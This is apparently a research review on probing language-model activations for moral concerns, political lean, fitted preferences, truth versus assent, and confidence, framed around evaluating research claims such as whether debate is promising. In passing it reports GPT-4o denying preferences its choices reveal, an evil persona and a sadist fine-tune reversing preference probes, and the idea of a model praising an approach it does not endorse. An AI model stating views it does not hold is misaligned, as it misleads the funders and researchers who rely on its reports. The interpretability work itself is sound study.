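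Each probe had 2,048 weights, was trained on 32 pairs, and classified every held-out sentence correctly in its best layer. But each concern had only 16 held-out sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

The main result is that the six moral directions share a component but remain mostly separate. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, had an average similarity of 0.013, so they were almost perpendicular.

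This comparison depends on how the neutral sentences are chosen. Let A and B be the average activations for two unrelated properties and N the average for neutral text, and suppose all three are perpendicular and have length 1. If both probes use the same neutral text, their directions are A − N and B − N, and the cosine between them is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. This similarity comes entirely from the shared N. Reblitz-Richardson ran a version of this with the non-moral properties and got 0.53. The figures of 0.26 and 0.013 don't have this problem because every sentence had its own neutral partner.

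Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and the study did not separate the two by including emotional sentences with no moral content as a control. Ying and colleagues found that plain cosines can be misleading. These probes distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, so a high score means that a sentence raises a moral concern, whether the action it describes is right or wrong.

The experiment on dilemmas may matter more for research judgments. Reblitz-Richardson trained 15 more probes on stories in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. If the model represented this conflict as a mixture of care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane containing the care and authority directions. On average, only 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two concerns, compared with 4% for planes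 of unrelated concerns. Similarly, probes for the separate considerations behind a judgment of "promising" might miss how a model represents the trade-off between them.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues studied 14 larger models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them before chat training and half after. They computed directions from differences between average activations on short moral scenarios, which GPT-5-mini had helped to write and people had checked. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by moral concern.

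Yu and colleagues tested five directions, and all five separated the posts in all seven models without chat training, though some only barely, with an AUROC not much above 0.55. They reported each direction at the layer where it worked best. Chat training changed the directions differently in different model families. For example, it strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

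Steering, which pushes a model's activations along a direction, gave clearer results. It changed the models' answers to a standard questionnaire about moral concerns, roughly in proportion to the strength of the push, for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. It also changed their answers about politics, reproducing the pattern found in people, where caring about loyalty, authority and sanctity goes with conservatism.

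### The style of a question and the verdict

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, separated the style of a moral question from its answer. Shi took everyday scenarios from ETHICS and two similar datasets and asked about them in terms of either a social rule or the effects on the people involved. The correct verdicts, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", came from the original datasets. Each combination of style and verdict had 180 training examples, so a probe couldn't predict the verdict from the style alone.

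In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the style direction correlated at 0.90 with style and 0.03 with the verdict. Scores along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with style. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. A probe for research claims could use the same design, with half of the arguments from existing results and half of the arguments from the importance of the problem supporting "promising".

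The style probe did much worse on new wording. On 32 questions that Shi wrote by hand, it identified the style of 19, or 59%, while a simple keyword list identified 24. The style direction was also unrelated to whether a model reasoned from rules or consequences when the question suggested neither. Shi concludes that the models are sensitive to the phrasing of moral questions, which is a weaker claim than that they have a style of moral reasoning.

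### Left and right

Researchers can usually train political probes to predict a recognised scale. Kim, Evans and Schein reported in 2025 that when a model wrote in the voice of an American lawmaker, probes on its activations could predict that lawmaker's position on a left–right scale based on voting records. Steering the model along the probes' directions made its writing more liberal or more conservative.

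In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of a single left–right axis, since a party such as France's National Front was widely described as far right but supported left-leaning economic policies. They built about 10,000 statements covering four dimensions: equality against markets, international against national priorities, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. In a plot of Llama-3-8B's activations, statements favouring markets (counted as right-wing) overlapped with statements favouring liberty (counted as left-wing). Separate directions for each dimension classified new statements well and could steer the output of eight models. A probe for "promising" could also need separate directions, since an approach may be important without being likely to work.

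*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used many more examples and a simpler label. Its data were 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by the member's party. A probe on layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945. When asked which party the member belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many tweets have no political content. The model can guess the wrong party for a bland holiday greeting, while the probe can give the same tweet a score near the middle.

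Tam then steered the model on 150 unfinished sentences about disputed issues. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by describing a fairer way to provide healthcare. When steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". Some completions also included quotations attributed to real politicians that Tam could not trace. So the direction influences which people and institutions the model cites, as well as the opinions it expresses.

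### Why training on truth might favour the left

Truth and political position can become correlated in a model even when it isn't trained on politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score possible responses so that developers can train a chat model to prefer the better ones. They trained reward models on datasets of truthful and untruthful answers, then used them to score left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements tended to score higher. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favored left-leaning statements, and larger models did so more strongly.

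One explanation is that the left-leaning statements in the test were true more often, at least where they depended on facts. Another is that the models had read more text in which reliable-sounding sources took left-leaning positions, so training on truthfulness also rewarded the politics that came with it. The truthfulness datasets might also have contained political items that favoured one side. Or the test statements might have differed in wording, with the left-leaning ones sounding more like the truthful answers in the training data. These explanations predict different results if researchers change the experiment:

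| Explanation | Test only on differences of value | Rewrite both sides in one neutral style | Remove political items from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning statements are true more often | lean disappears | lean remains | lean remains |
| The models learned the association from their original training text | lean remains | lean remains | lean remains |
| The truthfulness data favour one side | lean remains | lean remains | lean disappears |
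| The test statements differ in style | lean remains | lean disappears | lean remains |

The first column is based on the assumption that claims about values aren't true or false. A realist would dispute this, and could say that the lean remained because the left-leaning values were correct.

Reward models trained on human preferences lean left even though they never saw the truthfulness data, which suggests that political items in that data are not the whole explanation. Their lean fits the second explanation, but the people who supplied the preferences may have leaned left.

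In Tam's later steering experiment on a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, removing the party direction didn't make the model neutral. It still wrote that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis, but it also called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that the remaining left lean might come from the training text or from the people who rated the model's responses. It might also lie along other directions, or later layers might reconstruct what the experiment removed. Since the steered model leaned right on some topics, a general preference for the left can't fully explain its remaining bias.

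If a truth probe trained on facts gave a higher score to "governments should regulate AI" than to "governments should leave AI alone", the difference could reflect the facts behind the claims, the sources that usually make each claim, or the style of the sentences.

### Whether a score shows the model's own view

If the weights w of Tam's party probe give Republican tweets high scores, then −w gives Democratic tweets high scores, with the same AUROC of 0.945. The probe's accuracy shows that the model can tell the two parties apart, but not which party the model favors. Steering doesn't show this either, because it can push the same model toward either party.

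A researcher needs a neutral point to locate the model on the scale. The average tweet from Congress is one option, but it only shows whether the model is to the left or right of Congress. A different set of tweets could change the answer.

Shi's results for Qwen2.5-7B let a researcher compare a probe for moral verdicts with the model's own answers. The probe matched the dataset's label on all 240 test questions, but the model's answers matched it on only 61%. The probe therefore contradicted the model on about 93 questions, so it wasn't measuring what the model would say. Perhaps the model represented the generally accepted verdict but answered differently, for instance because chat training had made it reluctant to call things acceptable. Or the probe may have used some cue in the way the questions were built, since a perfect score on moral questions is suspicious for a small model.

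Although Internal Coherence Maximization takes its labels from the model's predictions, it may not reveal the model's own view. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models have latent moral reasoning abilities. But like Chinchilla, these models had learned only to predict text, so their most coherent verdicts may well have been the ones most people would give. The datasets can't distinguish a model's own view from the common one, because they mostly contain questions on which people agree.

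A view should also be fairly stable. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 moral dilemmas, asking each question in several formats and answer orders to average out the effects of wording. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill the kidnappers' leader. Across the dilemmas, most models usually kept to the moral rule. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering, or made the victims the model's family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

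People's judgments shift too, so these shifts don't show that the models lack views. In a survey of 132 people, the largest change, about 12 points, came from making the victims family members, and a person can consistently think that family matters more than strangers. But the shifts do mean that a probe's score for a bare sentence may not predict what the model will decide once details are added.

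Labels from two populations would give a more direct test of whether a successful probe has found the model's own view. A researcher could collect some moral statements that people in two countries judge alike and some that they judge differently, then train one probe on each country's verdicts. If both probes predicted their own country's verdicts on new disputed statements, the model would be representing both sets of opinions, though it couldn't hold both. If only one probe worked, the model might share that country's view, or might have been trained on more text from there. The researcher would still have to check which verdicts the model acts on when it has to choose.

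## Experiments with probes for a model's own preferences

Researchers have converted a model's choices between options into numbers and trained probes to predict those numbers from the model's activations. These probes target the model's own preferences and need no human verdicts to build.

### From choices to utilities

Most of this work uses the method from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

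They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an option as a number that varies from one choice to the next. The variation follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Here are some invented utilities:

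| Task | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a debate experiment | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Review the literature on debate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Clean a dataset | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The model picks the experiment over the review with probability Φ(1.0/√(0.36 + 0.64)) = Φ(1) = 0.84. It picks the review over the dataset with probability 0.81, and the experiment over the dataset with probability 0.98. In practice, the researcher starts from the choices and computes the values of every μ and σ that make those choices most probable.

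The fit would fail if the model usually picked the experiment over the review, the review over the dataset and the dataset over the experiment, because no values of μ could reproduce all three results. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, and utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'.

Adding 5 to every μ or doubling every μ and σ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a utility of −0.8 doesn't mean that the model dislikes cleaning datasets. This matters for a word like "promising", which implies a minimum standard. Researchers can use fitted utilities to rank debate above another approach, but to tell whether debate meets the standard, they need to include an option that represents that standard, such as "spend the money on the average project".

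Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations of a model reading that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to the choices. So the activations for "You receive a kayak" carry information about whether the model will choose the kayak over other options. But this information might be indirect. If a model nearly always ranks less poverty above free gifts, a probe that detects only the topic will predict many choices correctly.

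### How stable the preferences are

Preferences that changed with the wording of the question would be a poor target for a probe. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were similar each time.

The order of the options was more of a problem. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick option A regardless of which outcome was listed there, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because counting such pairs as 50–50 made the utilities fit the other choices better. But averaging over both orders removes a position bias whatever its cause, so the better fit isn't strong evidence of indifference.

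*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. That makes it risky to treat such a ranking as a fixed property of the model, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny this preference when asked directly, so the statements a model agrees with can differ from its choices on the same topic.

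*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found cycles that no single ranking can explain, and found that a mixture of several rankings often predicts new choices better. An invented case shows how consistent rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings of debate (D), interpretability (I) and red-teaming (R), each a third of the time:

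- D, then I, then R
- I, then R, then D
- R, then D, then I

The model then picks D over I, I over R, and R over D, each two times in three. A Thurstonian model would fit these choices best by giving all three options the same mean. A probe trained on those means would indicate indifference, although the model being probed was not indifferent between any two of the options.

A single ranking can still predict most choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four domains such as countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. This is compatible with the mixture result, since a second ranking could account for many of the choices that the first mispredicts.

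The same paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, which is a more serious problem for predicting what a model would do with a research budget. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described a model's later actions substantially better than its stated preferences. A question such as "Would you prefer a world in which debate works?" is therefore a weak test, and it would be better to ask the model to divide a fixed number of experiments between debate and competing methods.

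### A direction for the tasks a model prefers

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from real chats, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other.

The researchers fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict that utility. The probe's input is the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model has written anything. They used another 1,000 tasks to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights and kept the last 1,000 for testing. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

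Gilg and colleagues compared the probes' predictions with the utilities using Pearson's r, which is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. To test the probes on unfamiliar material, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained on 13 and tested on the one left out.

| Model | r on new tasks | r on a topic left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
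| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

These probes might only have learned what kinds of task each model likes. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate embedding model that did not make any of the choices. This probe measures how well the content of a task predicts the utility. The probes on the models' own activations did better in both models, and by a wider margin on topics left out of training.

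Changing the preference while keeping the task fixed is a stronger test. When the prompt said "You adore cheese" or the opposite, the change in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with the change in the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95). In another experiment, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography in which one sentence described either an interest or a dislike. When that sentence was switched from the dislike to the interest, the matching task had the largest increase in probe score out of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

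The best-known result involves an evil persona called Damien Kross, whose prompt says that he enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and wrote a response fulfilling each request into the model's turn. They subtracted the probe's score for the harmless version from its score for the harmful one. With the default assistant persona on Gemma, the difference was −4.52, so harmless responses scored higher. Under the evil persona it was +1.15. For the embedding model, the difference went from −3.23 to −1.01 and stayed negative, which suggests that the prompt's text alone doesn't explain the change on Gemma.

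This reversal appeared only on Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of the model's response. On Qwen, and on both models when the probe read the end of the user's message, the difference shrank towards zero but did not change sign. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, and the probe trained on the assistant predicted the persona's utilities with r = 0.243. The probe therefore did better than if it had simply tracked the assistant's preferences, but the correlation is weak. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist instead of prompting it, r fell to −0.10, and the probe was no longer useful. A probe's score for debate may reflect the preferences of whichever character the prompt has set up, and further training may leave the score unrelated to the model's preferences.

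Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma at layer 23, adding the preference vector over the words of one task and subtracting it over the words of the other. Across 150 task pairs, the probability of choosing the boosted task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative setting to 0.99 at the most positive, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. They picked the range of settings after seeing some of the results, but that choice is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

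Two other results limit what we can conclude from the steering. On Qwen, a pilot with ten pairs produced a swing of 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. And when the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's activations, about 98% of its choices stayed the same. So pushing along the direction can change Gemma's choices, but the direction isn't necessary for them, presumably because other directions carry the same information.

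None of the utilities concern whether research will succeed. A high utility for "Plan a debate experiment" would mean that the model likes that task more than, say, helping someone commit fraud. The model could like the task because it is harmless and interesting, while expecting the experiment to fail.

### The same probe on true and false statements

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on task choices, but the probe also separated true from false statements. They used common-sense claims, about 500 true and 500 false, and asked the model to say each one. Cohen's d between the two groups was about 1.9 on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen, which corresponds to AUROCs of roughly 0.91 and 0.82.

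One explanation is that saying true things is one of the many things an honest assistant likes. Consistent with this, when the prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, d went from +1.9 to −1.84, so false statements scored higher by nearly the same margin as true ones had before. A probe that tracked truth itself should have kept its sign, as the fact-trained probe of Sturgeon and colleagues nearly did during role-play.

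However, the embedding model's probe, which had no access to Gemma's activations, separated true from false statements about as well as the preference vector did, and its scores also reversed when the prompt ordered the model to lie. Perhaps false statements resemble content that assistants avoid, and an order to lie changes which content fits the conversation. So the overlap with truth is weaker evidence about Gemma's internal states than the reversal on harmful requests.

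The d of 1.9 could measure either the truth of the statements or the models' agreement with them, because the researchers kept only claims that both models had answered correctly three times out of three. The models therefore agreed with every true statement in the set and rejected every false one.

### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) claim directly that the two share a representation, in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", to Qwen2.5-14B and asked it to answer A for support or B for opposition, or to rate its support from 0 to 9.

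Lu and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. At layer 28, the first principal component accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.892 with the strength of the model's support, while no other component's correlation reached 0.3. They chose this layer because the first components from the two answer formats were most similar there (r = 0.761), and this similarity shows that the component doesn't just encode the letter A.

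Lu and colleagues then tested whether the axis also captured other kinds of judgment. In one task, the model classified 80 words, such as "Gain" and "Loss", as positive or negative. In another, it judged 100 statements about the order of letters, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", as right or wrong. For each task, they computed the first principal component of the model's activations, then scored the activations along that component and along the axis from the value statements. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the letters. They named the shared dimension the valence-assent axis, where valence means how good something is.

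Steering along the axis changed the model's judgments of value statements and of whether news headlines were positive. It also made the model choose "correct" over "incorrect" when the prompt offered the two words without a question, but didn't affect its choice between "apple" and "banana".

Steering also changed the model's reasoning. Lu and colleagues asked the model whether one word comes before another in the alphabet and told it to compare the letters before answering. When they steered it towards the wrong answer, it often supported that answer with a false comparison, such as that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, the model discussed their differences and answered no when steered one way, and discussed how they are classified and answered yes when steered the other way. Another AI model graded the reasoning for factual correctness and logical consistency,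 and its grades agreed well with those of human experts on 120 samples.

The researchers call this the subordination of reasoning. They steered the activations throughout, including while the model wrote the comparison, so the false step may be a direct effect of the steering rather than an attempt to justify an answer the model had already chosen. In either case, a model's arguments for debate aren't an independent check on its verdict, because one internal state could produce both.

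### Whether the axis is only agreement

The axis might represent agreement with whatever the prompt asserts, since the model endorses or rejects a statement in the value and letter tasks, but this can't be all it represents, because calling a headline positive isn't agreeing with it. The axis could also represent that the favourable answer comes next, as "support", "positive" and "right" are each the favourable answer of their pair. The effect on "correct" and "incorrect" fits this second reading, because there was no claim to judge. This reading also makes the steering on letters and words of the alphabet harder to interpret, because the model answered "right" or "wrong". Steering towards pleasant words would produce more answers of "right" even if the model's view of the alphabet hadn't changed. The headline task avoids this problem because its answers were the letters M and N.

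The evidence about truth is also narrow. The main test used 50 pairs of letters, and a follow-up used sums such as "1 + 2 = 3". Neither included negated statements or claims that depend on weighing evidence. The statements differed in little except whether they were correct and which answer the model was about to give, so the main direction of variation was almost certain to be one of those.

The supplement compares the axes themselves, which are much less alike than their scores. In Qwen2.5-14B, the judgment axis had a cosine similarity of 0.640 with the component for letters and 0.556 with the component for the valence of words. Two axes can still give nearly the same scores if they differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary, which is also why plain cosines were misleading in the tests by Ying and colleagues. The 0.995 therefore doesn't show that "good" and "true"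 are the same direction. They do partly overlap, though, since 0.64 is far above the value near 0 expected of random directions in so large a space.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted the correct answer on letters or the model's own answer:

| Model | Accuracy of its answers | AUROC for its own answers | AUROC for the correct answers | Similarity of the two axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
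| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 0.804 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 0.382 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.78 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 0.606 |

In seven of the eight models, the probe scores followed the model's own answer more closely than the correct one, so "assent" is a better name than "truth". The main model is the least informative here because its answers nearly always matched the correct ones. Mistral and Gemma were right about half the time, perhaps because they gave the same answer to almost every statement. If so, a perfect AUROC for their own answers would rest on the very few statements they answered differently. The largest model was the exception,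 as its scores ranked true statements above false ones almost perfectly although 22% of its answers were wrong. Larger models may therefore represent correctness more separately from the answers they go on to give.

### What a truth probe may be reading

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for cases where whether an answer is correct differs from whether the model believes it. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each question, about mathematics or film actors, eight times. Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question and asked the model, in a separate step, whether it believed each one. The analysis used only pairs where the model was confident in both answers. For example, a model answered that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gave that answer an 86% probability of being correct.

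Most correct answers are ones the model believes, so a direction trained on correctness picks up both properties. Suppose the activations encode belief twice as strongly as correctness, and the probe's direction is the average for correct, believed answers minus the average for wrong, disbelieved ones. In Lu's model of the activations, the scores come out as follows:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
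| Correct, and the model believes it | 10 |
| Wrong, but the model believes it | 6 |
| Correct, but the model doesn't believe it | −6 |
| Wrong, and the model doesn't believe it | −10 |

Such a probe is perfect on the first and last kinds and exactly backwards on the other two. In the experiments, directions trained on correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model believed above correct answers that it didn't. Even a plain difference of means between correct and incorrect answers did this in all eight tests that trained a direction on mathematics and applied it to films, or the reverse. The part of the direction associated with belief transferred between subjects in every model, but the part associated with correctness did not.

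Selecting confident disagreements makes the effect look larger than it would be over all answers, and a small model that is confidently wrong may have no better information for a probe to find. Still, the activations came from the end of the answer, before Lu asked for a judgment, so avoiding a direct question doesn't keep assent out of the activations. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar in conversation. It trained a truthfulness probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, froze it, and tracked its scores after the user replied. The scores moved with whichever answer the model kept.

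However, the role-play results of Sturgeon and colleagues and the largest Qwen model's scores on letters are evidence that a truth probe doesn't have to measure assent. A researcher still can't assume that a particular probe avoids measuring it.

A truth probe could give "debate is promising" a high score largely because the model endorses it. Suppose the probe's direction has a similarity of 0.64 to a pure measure of assent, and the rest of the direction, weighted 0.77, measures something only factual statements have. An easy true statement might have a value of 2 on both parts, for a total of 2 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.77 = 2.82 and a score of 0.94. If the model endorses the claim about debate just as firmly, the claim has a value of 2 on assent and 0 on the other part, so its total is 1.28 and its score is 0.78. That score would nearly match the model's stated confidence if it told a user it was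 80% sure. But the probe would only have detected the model's endorsement again, so the match would give the user no further evidence that the endorsement was justified.

Such a probe would still help catch a model that praises debate without endorsing it. But the probe only reads the model's own judgment from its activations, so a funder who wants to know whether to trust that judgment needs other evidence.

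### A control for assent

To test whether a probe tracks the model's assent to a claim or the claim's correctness, a researcher needs checkable research claims, such as which of two methods performed better in a published experiment. The model must be confidently wrong about some of them, including true results it rejects and false ones it accepts. The researcher records the probe's scores before asking the model whether it believes each claim.

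The wording of that question matters, since a probe might respond to the model being about to say "yes". In one check, Lu had the model answer with X or Y, swapped the letters' meanings, and averaged the results. The researcher should also include negated claims and probe the middle layers, since Poulis and colleagues found that early layers mix truth with negation. Jayabahu recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions, because a probe retrained for each condition can find a different feature each time.

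The checkable claims then show how much the score depends on each property. Let o be +1 for a correct claim and −1 for an incorrect one, and let s be +1 if the model believes the claim and −1 if it doesn't. An invented fit to the probe's totals might be

total = 0.2 + 0.5·o + 1.4·s

The model believes that debate is promising, so s = 1. Setting o requires choosing a standard, but assent alone predicts a total of 1.6 and a score of 0.83. If the probe gives the claim 0.83, the model's assent accounts for the whole score. If it gives 0.95, the total is about 2.9, and something other than assent has added about 1.3. The claim being correct would account for only 0.5 of that. The researcher would have to find the source of the rest, which might be how well known the approach is or how often the training text praised it.

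## Measures of confidence where no answer is marked correct

The control for assent works only on research claims that somebody can check, and most measures of confidence have the same limit. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance are true, so testing calibration means collecting many such claims and counting the true ones. For claims like "debate is promising", the count depends on who judges them. Suppose a model gives each of ten approaches a 0.8 chance of being promising. A lenient funder later judges that eight of them were, and a strict funder judges that five were. The model's scores are calibrated by the lenient funder's standard and 0.3 too high by the strict funder's.

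### Training on marked answers

Probes that predict correctness need the answers even earlier, during training, because their labels record whether each response was right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained an early version on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and compared each with the reference answer. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The training loss was the same as in logistic regression, so the best prediction for that question was 20/30, or about 0.67. The researchers added an extra output to make the prediction and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. It wasn't strictly a probe, because training changed the activations as well as the weights that read them.

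The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks, they ranked questions better than they estimated probabilities. For arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.928, but the Brier score was 0.194. The Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, so 0 is perfect and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. Adding arithmetic, coding and story completion to the training data lowered the Brier score for arithmetic to 0.042.

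The labels also depend on what the grader accepts. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number up to 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so it will seem to know the answer fairly well. Similarly, a grader who accepted any defensible verdict on debate would mark nearly every answer correct. If the grader accepted only their own verdict, the labels would measure how often the model agreed with them.

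Later correctness probes are still less reliable on unfamiliar material. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that probes transferred between sets of mathematics problems but not reliably from logic puzzles to mathematics. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.87 on questions like its training questions and 0.62 on different ones. A probe built on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, had an AUROC of 0.74 on the different questions. Trivia and claims about alignment research probably differ more than any of these datasets do, and without labels nobody can measure how much accuracy the probe loses.

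### How often the model repeats its verdict

A researcher can measure how stable a verdict is without an answer key. Suppose they ask a model in 20 separate conversations whether debate is a promising way to supervise models more capable than their judges, and it answers yes 18 times, a share of 0.9.

Free-text answers need sorting first, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy handles this in three steps, which Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, set out. The researcher samples about ten answers. A second model then groups them, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Finally the researcher computes the entropy of the groups,

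H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. For the claim about debate this gives

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

The entropy would be 1 bit for an even split and 0 bits for a unanimous verdict. It would also be 0.47 bits if the model had said *no* 18 times out of 20, so the entropy is only useful alongside the verdict.

Grouping answers is harder for judgments than for capital cities. If 6 of the 18 favourable answers were "promising for the next few years, but it won't scale", the grouping rule would split them off, because plain "promising" doesn't imply that answer, even though that answer implies "promising" on some readings. The shares would become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy would rise to 1.30 bits, although the model gave the same answers.

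Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single run. They recorded activations at the end of the question or the end of the answer, labelled each question as high or low entropy, and fitted a logistic regression. This required no reference answers. Across several models and four sets of factual questions, the probes identified high-entropy questions with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95.

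Semantic entropy probes also predicted wrong answers. On types of question left out of training, their AUROC for errors was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of probes trained on correctness, though sampling the answers did better still. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to probe because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. This is encouraging for evaluative claims, because semantic entropy is defined even if "debate is promising" has no truth value.

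However, their probes had unusually high AUROCs on a dataset of biomedical questions, even in early layers. The dataset contained many yes-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because there are few possible answers, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question. "Is debate promising?" is also a yes-no question, and a probe trained on trivia might predict low entropy for that reason alone, regardless of how the model would answer in 20 conversations.

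The share of 0.9 also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. If the verdict is a choice between two words, halving the temperature squares the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1 and the share rises to 0.99. Doubling it gives 3 to 1, or 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat-trained model looked badly calibrated on three tests, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it. They could check this because the tests had known answers. At 2.5, the share for debate would be about 0.71, but nobody could tell whether that was an improvement without an answer marked correct.

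### Stable verdicts on ambiguous questions

Moral dilemmas can show how stable a model's answers are when people don't expect a clear one. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. The researchers asked each question in three wordings, with the two actions in both orders, and computed the share of answers favouring each action. The entropy of those shares is semantic entropy applied to actions.

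Most models chose the sensible action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones, but a group that included GPT-4 and an early Claude model mostly had clear preferences in the ambiguous cases too. Their average entropy was equivalent to choosing one action about 80% of the time. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced both effects. If so, the same verdict on debate from all four models would be much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources.

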